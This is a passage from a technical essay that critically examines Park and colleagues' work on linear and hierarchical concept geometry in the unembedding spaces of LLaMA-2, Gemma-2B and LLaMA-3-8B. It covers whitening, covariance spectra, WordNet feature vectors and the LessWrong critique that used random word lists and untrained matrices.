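u + v → (1 + ηℓ)(u + v) and u − v → (1 − ηℓ)(u − v).

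The sum grows without limit, while the difference shrinks once the steps are small enough, so the two vectors end up pointing the same way. If this happens for language, the unembedding-side direction can replace the context-side one in the previous equation, and the concept directions for gender and language are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a model's predictions don't determine the angles. Gradient descent uses the ordinary coordinates at each step, so it can favour one of many solutions with the same predictions. The alignment theorem covers only part of the training problem and assumes that the vectors start out orthogonal to each other and equal in length. Random starting vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly satisfy this assumption.

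Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine between the context-side and unembedding-side directions for a concept was between 0.97 and 0.99. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, it was between 0.93 and 0.98. Different concepts had nearly orthogonal directions, which is less likely to happen by chance here than in LLaMA-2 because the chance level for the cosine in seven dimensions is 0.38.

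However, the directions were nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts were independent. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the vectors become long. The dot product between the two sides has to be large for the same concept but can stay moderate for different ones, and a moderate dot product between long vectors means a small cosine. If LLaMA-2 works the same way, ordinary orthogonality shows that the model distinguishes two concepts, but not that they are separable.

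The evidence for alignment is much weaker in LLaMA-2 than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues compared context-side differences with unembedding-side differences, using pairs of sentences from Winograd schemas, puzzles in which the two sentences differ by only one or two words. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones, against a chance level of 0.016. Noise in the differences must account for some of the gap between 0.042 and the 0.98 in the simulations. The evidence was stronger when they averaged over translated sentences. The French–Spanish context direction was then more similar to the French⇒Spanish unembedding direction than to unrelated ones. They acknowledge that the conditions for orthogonality may not hold in real models. The theory also doesn't explain why the results differed for Gemma-2B, which was also trained by a form of gradient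 descent.

### The covariance spectrum

A simpler explanation for the contrast needs no assumptions about concepts. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and let tr(Σ), its trace, be the sum of its eigenvalues. In this notation, the earlier formula for the typical cosine between unrelated vectors of similar length is

√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ).

The inverse square of the typical cosine between two unrelated vectors is tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), called the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions. As *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains, it equals n if n eigenvalues of Σ are equal and the rest are zero, and it falls as the eigenvalues become less equal. When the participation ratio is 100, two unrelated vectors have a typical cosine of 0.1, the same as two random directions in 100 dimensions.

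The formula applies to concept directions as well as single tokens. The difference between two random tokens has covariance 2Σ, and the mean of n such differences has covariance 2Σ/n. The factor 2/n cancels in the ratio, so the typical cosine between directions computed from random word pairs does not depend on the number of pairs.

Here are three invented spectra in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions:

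| Eigenvalues | Effective dimensions | Typical cosine before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Half equal to 3, half equal to 1 | 1,638 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| One equal to 1,000, the rest equal to 1 | 9.3 | 0.33 | 0.022 |

For the last row, tr(Σ) = 1,000 + 2,047 = 3,047 and tr(Σ²) = 1,000,000 + 2,047 = 1,002,047, so the cosine is 1,001/3,047 ≈ 0.33. A single axis with a third of the total variance is enough to fill an ordinary heatmap with visible entries, even if none of the concepts are related. In the second row, the variances differ by a factor of three, but the typical cosine hardly changes because many axes have a substantial share of the variance.

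If LLaMA-2's spectrum resembles the second row and Gemma-2B's the third, we would expect the contrast Park and colleagues saw. Anyone with the unembedding matrices can check this by computing two traces. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found this kind of distortion in several models. A shared dominant direction raised the ordinary cosines between unrelated representations, and an adjusted inner product brought the angles back to around 90 degrees.

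Whitening lowers the typical cosine to 1/√d whatever the vectors encode, so large off-diagonal entries would also disappear from a heatmap of directions for random word pairs. Their disappearance from the Gemma-2B heatmap is evidence that the model's ordinary coordinates are uneven, but not that the remaining small entries reflect causal separability. Flattening the spectrum does not explain, however, why directions for related concepts remain close together in blocks.

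### Choices in estimating the covariance

The whitened angles also depend on how one computes the covariance matrix, and researchers have made different choices.

Park and colleagues subtract the mean unembedding vector μ when they compute the covariance Σ. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) does not, so it uses Σ + μμᵀ in place of Σ. Subtracting μ from every token leaves the concept directions unchanged but changes the matrix used to compare them. If m = Σ^(−1/2)μ is the mean in whitened coordinates, leaving the mean in divides the contribution of components along m to the inner product by 1 + |m|² and changes nothing perpendicular to m. For example, if two whitened unit vectors are orthogonal and each has a component of 0.3 along m, their cosine without centring approaches −0.09/0.91 ≈ −0.10 as |m| grows. Centring has little effect on the cosine between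 directions with small components along m.

The mean can matter in practice. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the participation ratio to measure the diversity of language models' output, and notes that the mean direction dominates the spectrum of its embeddings unless it is removed first.

Another choice is how much weight to give each token. Yokoi found that, on a test of sentence similarity, frequency weights raised the score of GloVe, an older set of word vectors, from 52.2 out of 100 with uniform weights to 66.9.

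Frequency weights would be harder to use for the causal inner product. Yokoi gives the frequency of "the" as 5.9 per cent. With weights p, the effective number of words is 1/Σp² (Σ here denotes a sum). "The" alone keeps this below 1/0.059² ≈ 290, far fewer than the 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions of these models. Axes on which only rare words vary would have almost no weighted variance, and whitening would greatly magnify them.

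The choice of tokens has a similar effect. Muchane and colleagues kept 186,032 of Gemma 2-2B's 256,128 tokens, discarding the rare and meaningless ones. If the mean of the discarded 27 per cent differs from the mean of the rest by a vector δ, this difference adds 0.27 × 0.73 × δδᵀ ≈ 0.2 δδᵀ to the covariance of the full vocabulary. Whitening with the full vocabulary therefore shrinks the axis that separates word fragments and rare tokens from ordinary words, so discarding those tokens changes the angles of any concept direction with a component along that axis. Acharya and colleagues compute a separate covariance matrix for each language. This removes the variance between languages, so whitening no longer shrinks the directions that distinguish them.

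Researchers may also regularise the matrix by replacing Σ with Σ + λI, where λ is now a small positive number. This limits how much whitening can magnify the axes with the least variance, which may matter in newer models, since Acharya and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue in Gemma 2 is about 160,000 times the smallest. Setting λ = 0 gives full whitening, and the angles approach the ordinary ones as λ grows. In the earlier example with covariance diag(100, 1), the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0 with full whitening, 0.05 with λ = 0.1, 0.33 with λ = 1, and 0.98 with the ordinary dot product. A regularised inner product can therefore fail to make separable concepts orthogonal even if the theory is right.

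The free matrix D doesn't change which basis concepts should be orthogonal, but it affects how to interpret the LLaMA-2 result. If M = I, Theorem 3.4 gives CCᵀ = I and Σ = CD⁻¹Cᵀ, so the concept directions are the principal axes of the covariance matrix. The ordinary dot product is then a causal inner product, however unequal the eigenvalues are. Ordinary and whitened angles could therefore both be close to 90 degrees because the spectrum is nearly flat, because concepts lie along the principal axes, or because nearly all directions are close to perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. The heatmaps cannot distinguish these explanations, although the large ordinary inner products for word frequency suggest that concepts do not all lie exactly along the principal axes.

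### Noise from short word lists

The remaining choice is the number of word pairs. Noise in the pairs makes related concepts look less related, as the earlier calculation for male⇒female showed. The following figures are also a calculation, not a measurement. Suppose that the noise in each pair has nine times the squared length of the signal. For two concepts with n pairs each, the earlier formula then gives an expected cosine of approximately

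true cosine × 1 / (1 + 9/n).

| Pairs per concept | Fraction of the true cosine that remains | Measured value of a true 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the smallest list) | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 11 (male⇒female) | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 21 (the median) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 63 (noun⇒plural) | 0.88 | 0.44 |

A true cosine of 0.5, the size predicted for two language concepts that share French, would look weak if each list had only four pairs. The language lists have 22 to 46 pairs, which helps explain why their block is visible in the heatmap. Pronoun⇒possessive has only four pairs, so it could be clearly related to another concept and still have a pale entry.

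Noise can affect the ordinary heatmap more than the whitened one. If the noise is distributed like differences between random tokens, the noise in two concept directions has a typical cosine of 0.33 under the most uneven spectrum above. With the same ratio of noise to signal, it contributes about 0.69 × 0.33 ≈ 0.23 to the cosine between two concepts with four pairs each, but only 0.04 if each has 63 pairs. After whitening, the contribution is at most 0.015. Some of the large ordinary entries for Gemma-2B may come from noise in short lists rather than from a relationship between the concepts. If so, they should shrink as the lists get longer.

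To correct for the shrinkage, one can split each concept's list into two halves, compute a direction from each half, and measure the cosine h between the two directions. The corresponding value for the full list is r = 2h/(1 + h). Dividing the measured cosine between two concepts by the square root of the product of their r values estimates the true cosine. With 20 pairs per concept and the noise assumed here, h would be 0.53 and r would be 0.69, so a measured cosine of 0.345 would be corrected to 0.5. This correction only works for errors that are independent from one pair to the next. For instance, it would not remove the effect of German capital letters in French⇒German, which many of the pairs share.

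## The WordNet test in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, 2024

The 27 concepts in the first paper all come from opposed pairs such as "king" and "queen". Many concepts have no such pairs. A dog is an animal, for example, but no word differs from "dog" only in not naming an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the theory to such concepts and tested it on hundreds of categories in Gemma-2B and in LLaMA-3-8B, a later model from Meta. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch wrote both papers, and Yibo Jiang joined them for the second.

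### From opposed pairs to yes/no attributes

In the new theory, an attribute such as "is an animal" has a list of words it applies to. One category lies below another if every word on its list is also on the other's. Mammal lies below animal because every mammal word is also an animal word.

Animal and mammal are not causally separable, since nothing can be a mammal without being an animal, so the first theory makes no prediction about the angle between them. Park and colleagues therefore also required that adding the animal direction to a context vector raise the odds of animal words against other words without changing the odds between mammals and birds. If it also favoured mammals, it would be a mixture of two concepts. In a conference talk with the same title as the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) gave the example of the prompt "I have a", where adding the animal direction should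 favour "tiger" and "dog" over "flower" and "car".

Theorem 4 follows almost directly. Let g(y) be the whitened vector of word y, as before, and let u be the animal direction, scaled to length one. Adding u to the context vector (in the matching coordinates) changes the log odds of "tiger" against "dog" by u·(g(tiger) − g(dog)). This must be zero, so all animal words have the same projection onto u. The same argument applies to any two words that are not animals. The projection must be larger for animals than for other words, and with a suitable choice of origin,

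u·g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not,

for some positive number b.

The number b gives the direction a natural length. Park and colleagues define the feature vector of animal as v_animal = b u. Every animal word then satisfies v_animal·g(y) = b² = |v_animal|². The earlier concept directions had no meaningful length, so the difference between two of them would not have been meaningful either.

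No real model can satisfy Theorem 4 exactly for ordinary categories. In Gemma-2B, the projection onto u would have to take one value for every animal token and another for all the rest of the 256,000 tokens. That would make u perpendicular to every difference between two non-animal token vectors. These differences almost certainly span all 2,048 dimensions, so u would have to be zero. Park and colleagues expected the theorem to hold approximately, with the projections of animal words scattered narrowly around b.

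### Hierarchical orthogonality

Theorem 8 has four parts:

| Part | These two vectors are perpendicular | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | v_animal and v_mammal − v_animal | a category, and the step down to a subcategory |
| (b) | v_animal and v_bird − v_mammal | a category, and a contrast inside it |
| (c) | v_animal − v_plant and v_bird − v_mammal | a contrast between categories, and a contrast inside one of them |
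| (d) | v_mammal − v_animal and v_dog − v_mammal | two successive steps down |

To prove (a), take the dot product of v_mammal − v_animal with three kinds of word. By Theorem 4 it is

- |v_mammal|² − |v_animal|² for a mammal such as "dog",
- −|v_animal|² for another animal, such as "robin",
- 0 for a word such as "car".

Adding v_mammal − v_animal to a context vector therefore raises the odds of mammals against other animals without changing the odds within either group. This difference is thus the direction for the contrast "other animal ⇒ mammal". Every word in this contrast is an animal, so adding v_animal must leave the contrast unchanged. Park and colleagues conclude that v_animal and v_mammal − v_animal are orthogonal "by the property of the causal inner product".

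Theorem 4 gives v_animal·(g(dog) − g(robin)) = 0, which relates a feature vector to a difference between words, whereas part (a) relates two feature vectors. This last step therefore assumes that v_mammal − v_animal points the same way as the typical difference between a mammal word and a non-mammal animal word. The definition of the causal inner product covers only separable concepts, and nested concepts such as animal and mammal are not separable, so whether whitening also works for them is an open question that measurement can help answer.

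The other parts need little more. Part (a) is equivalent to v_animal·v_mammal = |v_animal|², and the same holds for bird, so subtracting one equation from the other gives (b). For (c), adding v_plant should not change the odds between birds and mammals either. For (d), multiplying out the dot product gives

|v_mammal|² − |v_mammal|² − |v_animal|² + |v_animal|² = 0.

The paper also claims that the feature vectors of a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a polytope, and that for natural categories this polytope is a simplex.

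### Bird and mammal should be similar

Part (a) does not make animal and mammal orthogonal. Suppose that

v_animal = (3, 0, 0), v_mammal = (3, 4, 0), v_bird = (3, 0, 4).

The step from animal to mammal is (0, 4, 0), which is perpendicular to v_animal as required. But the cosine between animal and mammal is 3/5 = 0.6, and the cosine between mammal and bird is 9/25 = 0.36. Park and colleagues predict this kind of similarity, because both subcategories inherit the animal component. The theory in the first paper predicted only which cosines should be zero, while this version also predicts which feature vectors should be close together.

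The zero cosines here are also less automatic than those for separable concepts. If v_child and v_parent were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between v_child − v_parent and v_parent would be −1/√2 ≈ −0.71, because v_parent appears in both with opposite signs. High dimension alone does not make this cosine zero, but nested word lists can, as the authors later showed with controls.

However, Theorem 8 does not strictly imply that siblings are similar. If v_mammal = (3, 3, 0) and v_bird = (3, −3, 0), parts (a) and (b) still hold, but the two vectors are perpendicular. For siblings to be similar, the component that distinguishes mammals from animals in general must also not be too strongly opposed to the one that distinguishes birds. Finding similar siblings therefore provides information about the model beyond what the theorem implies. Shared words are unlikely to explain the similarity,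 because few words name both a mammal and a bird.

### The word lists

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each meaning to more general ones. For instance, mammal.n.01, the first noun sense of "mammal", lies below animal.n.01. Each category's list contains all the words under it, to which Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They used the tokens that begin with a space, which stand for whole words. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

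This test is far larger than the one with 27 concepts, and Park and colleagues did not choose the categories one at a time. But WordNet's hierarchy is untidy, with categories such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate" below "animal", so for their illustrations with mammals, birds and fish they used lists from ChatGPT-4, which they checked by hand. When a category had several parents in WordNet, they used one, and they merged any parent that had a single child with that child. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also needs a single token for each word, so it cannot include Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player.

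### Estimating a feature vector

A good estimate of v_animal should put animal words far from the rest of the vocabulary and close to one another. Linear discriminant analysis is a standard method for finding a direction that does both. Let μ be the average whitened vector of the words on a list, and S their covariance matrix. The estimate is

u = S⁻¹μ / |S⁻¹μ|, v = (u·μ) u.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the words vary less. For example, if μ = (2, 2) and S = diag(4, 1), then S⁻¹μ = (0.5, 2). The two components of μ are equal, but the second gets more weight because the words vary less along that axis. The factor u·μ makes the length of v equal to the average projection of the listed words onto u.

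S cannot be inverted when there are fewer words than dimensions. Fifty words differ from their average in at most 49 independent directions, so they seem not to vary at all in the other 1,999 dimensions of Gemma-2B's space. A method that looks for a direction on which the words agree could therefore produce a spurious result. Almost any 50 words, however unrelated, have exactly the same projection onto some direction, but a fifty-first word would have a different one.

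Park and colleagues therefore used the Ledoit-Wolf estimator, which replaces S by

(1 − ρ)S + ρmI,

where m is the average eigenvalue of S and the method chooses ρ, between 0 and 1, from the data. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists and no direction looks perfect merely because the list is short. As ρ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the plain average μ. Park and colleagues tried the plain average too and found that the projections of words onto it were more scattered. They nevertheless describe the two estimates as similar.

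### Results on held-out words

To test whether feature vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70 per cent of the words on its list and projected the other 30 per cent onto it. They divided each projection by the length of the feature vector. Under Theorem 4, the result should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. For most categories of both nouns and verbs, the results averaged close to 1 for the held-out words and close to 0 for random words.

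The result for held-out words is good evidence that the words in each list have something in common in the model's vocabulary, because the estimate had not used the held-out words and the test could have failed. The result is probably somewhat inflated, though, since the lists count "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" as separate words. If a split puts "dog" on one side and "dogs" on the other, a feature vector could work on held-out words partly because forms of the same word have similar vectors. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side would remove this advantage.

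The result for random words is much weaker evidence. Whitening subtracts the mean, so the average projection of the whole vocabulary is zero along every direction, including meaningless ones.

Random words are also the easiest non-members to exclude. Under Theorem 4, "dog" and "car" should both have zero projection onto v_bird. But if v_mammal is close to the average mammal word, this conflicts with the similarity between the siblings v_mammal and v_bird. In the example with a cosine of 0.36, mammal words would average about 0.36 on the scale where birds are at 1. So the more similar siblings are, the worse Theorem 4 would hold for the words most likely to be confused with members. Projecting mammal words onto the bird vector would have measured this.

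### Results on the angles

For each noun category, Park and colleagues then computed the cosine between v_parent and v_child − v_parent. The values were close to zero, as part (a) predicts. The cosines between successive steps down the hierarchy were also close to zero, as part (d) predicts. The verb categories gave similar results.

They also compared the cosines between the feature vectors themselves with WordNet distances, measured in links. Categories a few links apart had similar vectors, including siblings as well as parents and children. Of the results on angles, the similarity of siblings is the hardest to explain without reference to meaning.

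LLaMA-3-8B showed the same pattern for nouns, with about 400 categories, so the results are unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of Gemma, such as its use of the same vectors for input and output.

When Park and colleagues centred the Gemma-2B vectors but did not whiten them, v_parent and v_child − v_parent were no longer close to orthogonal. This comparison is cleaner than the one between LLaMA-2 and Gemma because the model and the words were the same. However, leaving out whitening changes the estimates as well as the angles, because the Ledoit-Wolf method pulls S towards equal variance in every direction, and what counts as equal variance depends on the coordinates. The comparison shows that the result depends on whitening somewhere in the procedure, but not whether whitening works because it respects the meaning of concepts or because it evens out a lopsided spectrum.

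### The intervention table

Park and colleagues also calculated what happens when one adds a parent contrast, such as v_animal − v_plant, to a context vector. They scaled the contrast to length one and recorded the change in log odds for every pair of words with one from each side. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over pairs:

| Contrast added | Change in its own log odds | Contrast inside it | Change in that contrast's log odds |
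|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, adding plant⇒animal multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by e^5.13 ≈ 170, while the average log odds of reptiles against mammals hardly change. The third row is a less clear test because many athletes are also players.

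These changes are the same for every prompt, as in the steering test on "king" and "queen", so the table describes the vocabulary's geometry and involves no text generation.

The averages are near zero, but individual pairs often change a lot. The standard deviation is 1.22 in log odds, so a typical change multiplies or divides a mammal–reptile pair's odds by about 3.4. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, about two pairs in five change by more than 1 (a factor of 2.7) and one in ten by more than 2 (a factor of 7.4). Using this vector to make a model talk about animals would also make it noticeably more likely to mention some animals than others.

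This matters for the theory because Theorem 4 is about individual words. Its proof needs the odds of "tiger" against "dog" to stay fixed, and an average change of zero over many pairs is a much weaker condition. The spreads in the table are 1.22, 1.54 and 1.14, compared with √2 ≈ 1.41 for an arbitrary direction and pairs of random tokens. So the parent contrasts disturb individual pairs inside a category about as much as an arbitrary vector of the same length would. Unlike such a vector, they also produce a large change in their own log odds.

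Even that change is partly a result of the method, because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for this table from the full word lists and then measured the effect on the same words. If both lists instead contained n random words, and u pointed from one list's average to the other's, the words would still be separated along u by an average of about √(2d/n). In Gemma-2B this is 9.1 for lists of 50 words and 2.9 for lists of 500. The value of 14.42 for scientist⇒contestant is well above what random lists of at least 50 words should give, so those words must have much in common. The value of 5.13 is harder to interpret without the lengths of the animal and plant lists, although both are likely to be long. Measuring the change on held-out words would have avoided the problem.

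### The version of June 2024

Park and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2024. That version tested only Gemma-2B and had no intervention table or comparison with the ordinary dot product.

The earlier version tested the existence of feature vectors with an 80/20 split and used random words as the only baseline. Its error bars showed 1.96 standard errors, which indicate how precisely an average was measured. Theorem 4 concerns how much individual words differ, and the error bars give little information about that. With 100 test words, for example, a standard deviation of 0.5 would appear as an error bar of only about 0.1. The final version shows standard deviations.

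The main evidence for orthogonality was a heatmap of the cosines between all the steps v_child − v_parent in the noun hierarchy. Steps from 593 categories make about 175,000 pairs, but part (d) applies only to the fewer than 600 pairs that consist of a step and the one directly above it. Most of the others come from unrelated parts of the hierarchy, so their cosines would be near zero by chance in 2,048 dimensions. The June version did not plot part (a) across the hierarchy. It said that the other parts followed from the orthogonality of successive steps, but this is true only if each step is also orthogonal to the vector of the topmost category.

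The 2024 test also had no baseline for the angles. Controls using a shuffled vocabulary, randomly chosen parents or separately sampled word lists came later. Readers in June 2024 could see that the cosines were small, but not how small they would have been for meaningless categories.

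## Emotion words, random word sets and untrained matrices, 2024

Three months after Park and colleagues first posted their WordNet results, a short critical post on the forum LessWrong, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), remade their animal plots using emotion words and lists of unrelated objects. The new plots looked much like the old ones. A commenter wrote that they and Euan Ong had doubted Park and colleagues' paper for a similar reason, and that Ong was already experimenting with random matrices and made-up hierarchies. Ong later co-wrote a longer version with Golechha, Bushnaq and two others, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024), which added a mathematical argument and an experiment with a random matrix.

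The forum profile of Nandi Schoots, another of the five, dates the first post to 27 September 2024 and the longer one to 7 December. The longer post also appeared in the blog-post track of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that also accepted Park and colleagues' paper. ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* gives a submission deadline of 22 November 2024, so most of the argument was presumably finished before it was posted on the forum. The conference displayed the posters in Singapore in April 2025.

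The ICLR abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the orthogonality results as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This criticism covers the first paper as well as the second, but all the experiments use the second paper's method, and none retests the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2.

Their objections to the first paper are about its definitions. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also playing cards, so one pair can stand for several concepts. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem, since "man" and "woman" are not cards. The critics also point out that concepts such as truthfulness and sycophancy have no obvious single-token pairs. Averaging does not help here, and neither does the second paper's method, which still needs lists of single tokens.

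### The three experiments

Golechha and colleagues used Park and colleagues' published code with the same settings and changed only the inputs.

For the first experiment, the critics asked ChatGPT for words in six categories: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The joy list includes "mirth" and "bliss", and the sadness list "anguish" and "melancholy". The critics plotted the emotion words in the plane spanned by the vector for sadness and the vector for all emotions together. The joy words were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites.

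The second experiment used five meaningless categories, each a list of about 100 objects, again from ChatGPT. One list begins "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus", "submarine". When the critics treated these lists as subcategories of one large category, the plot showed the same apparent orthogonality as the plot for animals.

The third test used the animal lists again but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The pattern still appeared. A random matrix contains no information about language, so the pattern in this test must come from the word lists and the method of estimation.

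### What the plot shows

All three experiments rely on a type of scatter plot that Park and colleagues used to illustrate their theory. In the original, each point is a token in the plane spanned by v_animal and v_mammal. Mammal words lie at the upper right, other animals lower on the right, and the rest of the vocabulary around the origin.

A reader of the December post asked why anyone would expect the plot to look different. The mammal words help determine both vectors, so they are bound to lie far along both axes. The reader also asked what the plot had to do with orthogonality, since v_mammal and v_animal are not supposed to be orthogonal. After checking the code, the reader added that the vertical axis seemed to be v_mammal with its component along v_animal removed. If so, the axes are perpendicular by construction.

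We can calculate what the plot should look like for random words. We treat the whitened token vectors as random, with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, and use the plain average of a list as its feature vector. Each token vector has a squared length of about d, and different ones are nearly perpendicular, so the average of n of them has a squared length of about d/n. A word on the list makes up 1/n of the average, so its dot product with the average is also about d/n, and its projection onto that direction is about √(d/n). A word not on the list has a projection around 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

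In Gemma-2B, with d = 2,048, five lists of 100 random words would give these positions:

| Words | Horizontal position (all five lists) | Vertical position (first list) |
|---|---|---|
| First list | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Other four lists | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Rest of the vocabulary | 0 | 0 |

Individual words scatter around these positions with a standard deviation of about 1. The animal plot shows the same arrangement, which also agrees on average with Theorem 4, which requires every listed word to have the same dot product with its category's vector. The reader was right that a plot like this cannot distinguish mammals from a random set of words if the same words are used to estimate the vectors and to test them. Park and colleagues state in an appendix that they estimated the vectors for this plot from the full lists. If they had plotted only held-out words, the random ones would have scattered around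 the origin.

The method produces the same plot shape from any nested lists of words, whether or not the words have anything in common. The critics therefore show that the plot is not evidence for the theory, but their own plots are not evidence that the model's animal categories are like random ones.

### Drawing words from Gemma's vocabulary

The distance from the origin is more informative than the shape. Suppose the 100 words on a list share a component of length 4 in the whitened space. Their average then has a squared length of about 16 + 20.5 = 36.5, so the words lie about 6.0 from the origin along the feature vector, compared with 4.5 for random words.

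Another reader, who suspected that the words ChatGPT calls random are not random enough, found such a difference. This reader drew four sets of tokens directly from Gemma's vocabulary and repeated the analysis. The sets still formed the corners of a simplex in a three-dimensional plot, but lay closer to the centre than the animal categories did. In the two-dimensional plot, the pattern was less clear than in the critics' version. One of the critics agreed that most words on the ChatGPT lists seemed to be objects or organisms.

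The "nonsense" categories had some meaning. "Penguin" and "tiger" are animals, "sandwich" and "pasta" are foods, and nearly all the words are concrete nouns, which a language model might well represent by similar vectors. Drawing tokens from the vocabulary is a better control, although it includes word fragments and rare tokens that no list of animals would contain. Random words with the same frequency and part of speech as the animal words would be the best match. The reader gave no measured distances, so the size of the difference is unknown.

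The simplex is even less informative than the scatter plot. Any four points form a simplex, in this case a tetrahedron, unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, any set of up to 2,049 randomly placed points forms a simplex with probability 1. Golechha and colleagues similarly point out that a new random vector will almost never fall inside the convex hull of the existing ones, which is the region they enclose, so categories will form the corners of a polytope whether or not they are meaningful.

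Park or one of his co-authors replied on the forum that the contribution was to give feature vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. The reply also said that, under the theory, words should be concentrated at the corners, though in practice they are somewhat dispersed. This is a stronger prediction than the existence of a simplex, but testing it again requires words that were not used to place the corners.

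### Are sadness and joy orthogonal?

The critics had plotted joy words against the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, but had not estimated a vector for joy. In the same reply, the author estimated one from the critics' lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between the sadness and joy vectors.

The cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness is ten times the chance level of 0.022 in Gemma-2B, so the two vectors are neither orthogonal nor opposed. Shared words could in principle produce such a value, because the expected cosine between two lists of random words equals the fraction of words they share. The anger and disgust lists do overlap, since "displeasure" and "disdain" both appear among the few examples that the critics print for each. But joy and sadness would have to share more than a fifth of their words to reach 0.22 this way, which is unlikely for opposites.

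How can the joy words lie around zero on the sadness axis if the cosine is 0.22? The choice of axes can explain it. Take these three vectors:

v_emotion = (1, 0, 0), v_sadness = (1, 1.9, 0), v_joy = (1, 0, 1.9).

The cosine between sadness and joy is 1/(1 + 1.9²) ≈ 0.22. If the plot's vertical axis is v_sadness with its component along v_emotion removed, that axis is the second coordinate, and joy's value on it is exactly 0. Everything that joy and sadness have in common then lies along the horizontal axis, so a reader who looks only at the vertical axis will conclude that they are unrelated.

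According to the critics, Park and colleagues argued by email that some contexts should raise the probability of both "sad" and "joy", so there is no reason to expect a negative cosine. This is convincing, because words with opposite meanings can appear in the same contexts, and the unembedding vectors have to reflect where words appear. After "She was overcome with", for example, both kinds of emotion word become more likely than "carburettor".

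According to the critics, Park and colleagues based this argument on the claim that joy and sadness are causally separable. That claim is harder to accept, because if they were separable, the theory would predict a cosine of zero, and 0.22 would be evidence against the theory. There would also have to be words for joy and sadness at once, and these are rare, though "bittersweet" may be one. It makes more sense to treat joy and sadness as siblings under emotion, like mammal and bird under animal, for which Park and colleagues expect a moderate positive cosine.

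So this example neither refutes the theory nor confirms that separable concepts are orthogonal. It shows how easily one can misread an angle from a two-dimensional plot.

### Steering between opposites

The critics still worried about steering. They argued that if opposites are nearly orthogonal, a concept no longer corresponds to a direction that one can follow both ways, so subtracting joy would not produce sadness.

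With the three vectors above we can check what happens. Suppose the average joyful word lies at v_joy, the average sad word at v_sadness, and unrelated words at the origin. A steering vector changes the score of each group by its dot product with that group's position:

| Vector added to the context | Joyful words | Sad words | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| −v_joy | −4.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| v_sadness − v_joy | −3.6 | +3.6 | 0 |
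| v_joy − v_sadness | +3.6 | −3.6 | 0 |

Subtracting v_joy makes sad words more likely relative to joyful ones, but less likely relative to everything else. The text therefore becomes less emotional overall, which is a reasonable meaning for "not joyful". Replacing joy with sadness requires adding the difference between the two vectors (sadness minus joy), and subtracting that difference steers the other way.

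This also agrees with the first paper, where male/female is one direction with two ends. "Is joyful" is a yes/no attribute, with every word that isn't joyful at the opposite end of its direction.

Whitening affects only the choice of steering vector, not the effect of adding a given vector. The critics are right that using −v_joy as a sadness vector gives disappointing results, but the remedy is to use the contrast between joy and sadness instead.

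### Six tokens in six dimensions

The mathematical argument begins with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, so the theory's predictions hold for any categories.

Let the six tokens a, b, c, d, e and f have linearly independent vectors in six dimensions, and let these be the rows of a 6 × 6 matrix X. For simplicity, leave the mean in place. Whitening multiplies X by (XᵀX/6)^(−1/2), and the dot products between the whitened rows are then the entries of

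6 X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ = 6 X X⁻¹ (Xᵀ)⁻¹ Xᵀ = 6I.

The matrix X cancels, so the whitened vectors are perpendicular and equal in length whatever the original vectors were. From here on, we scale them to length one.

Now invent some categories. In the example from *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". The post gives the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c. With that choice, part (a) of Theorem 8 fails:

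(a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = −(a + b + c)·(b + c) = −2.

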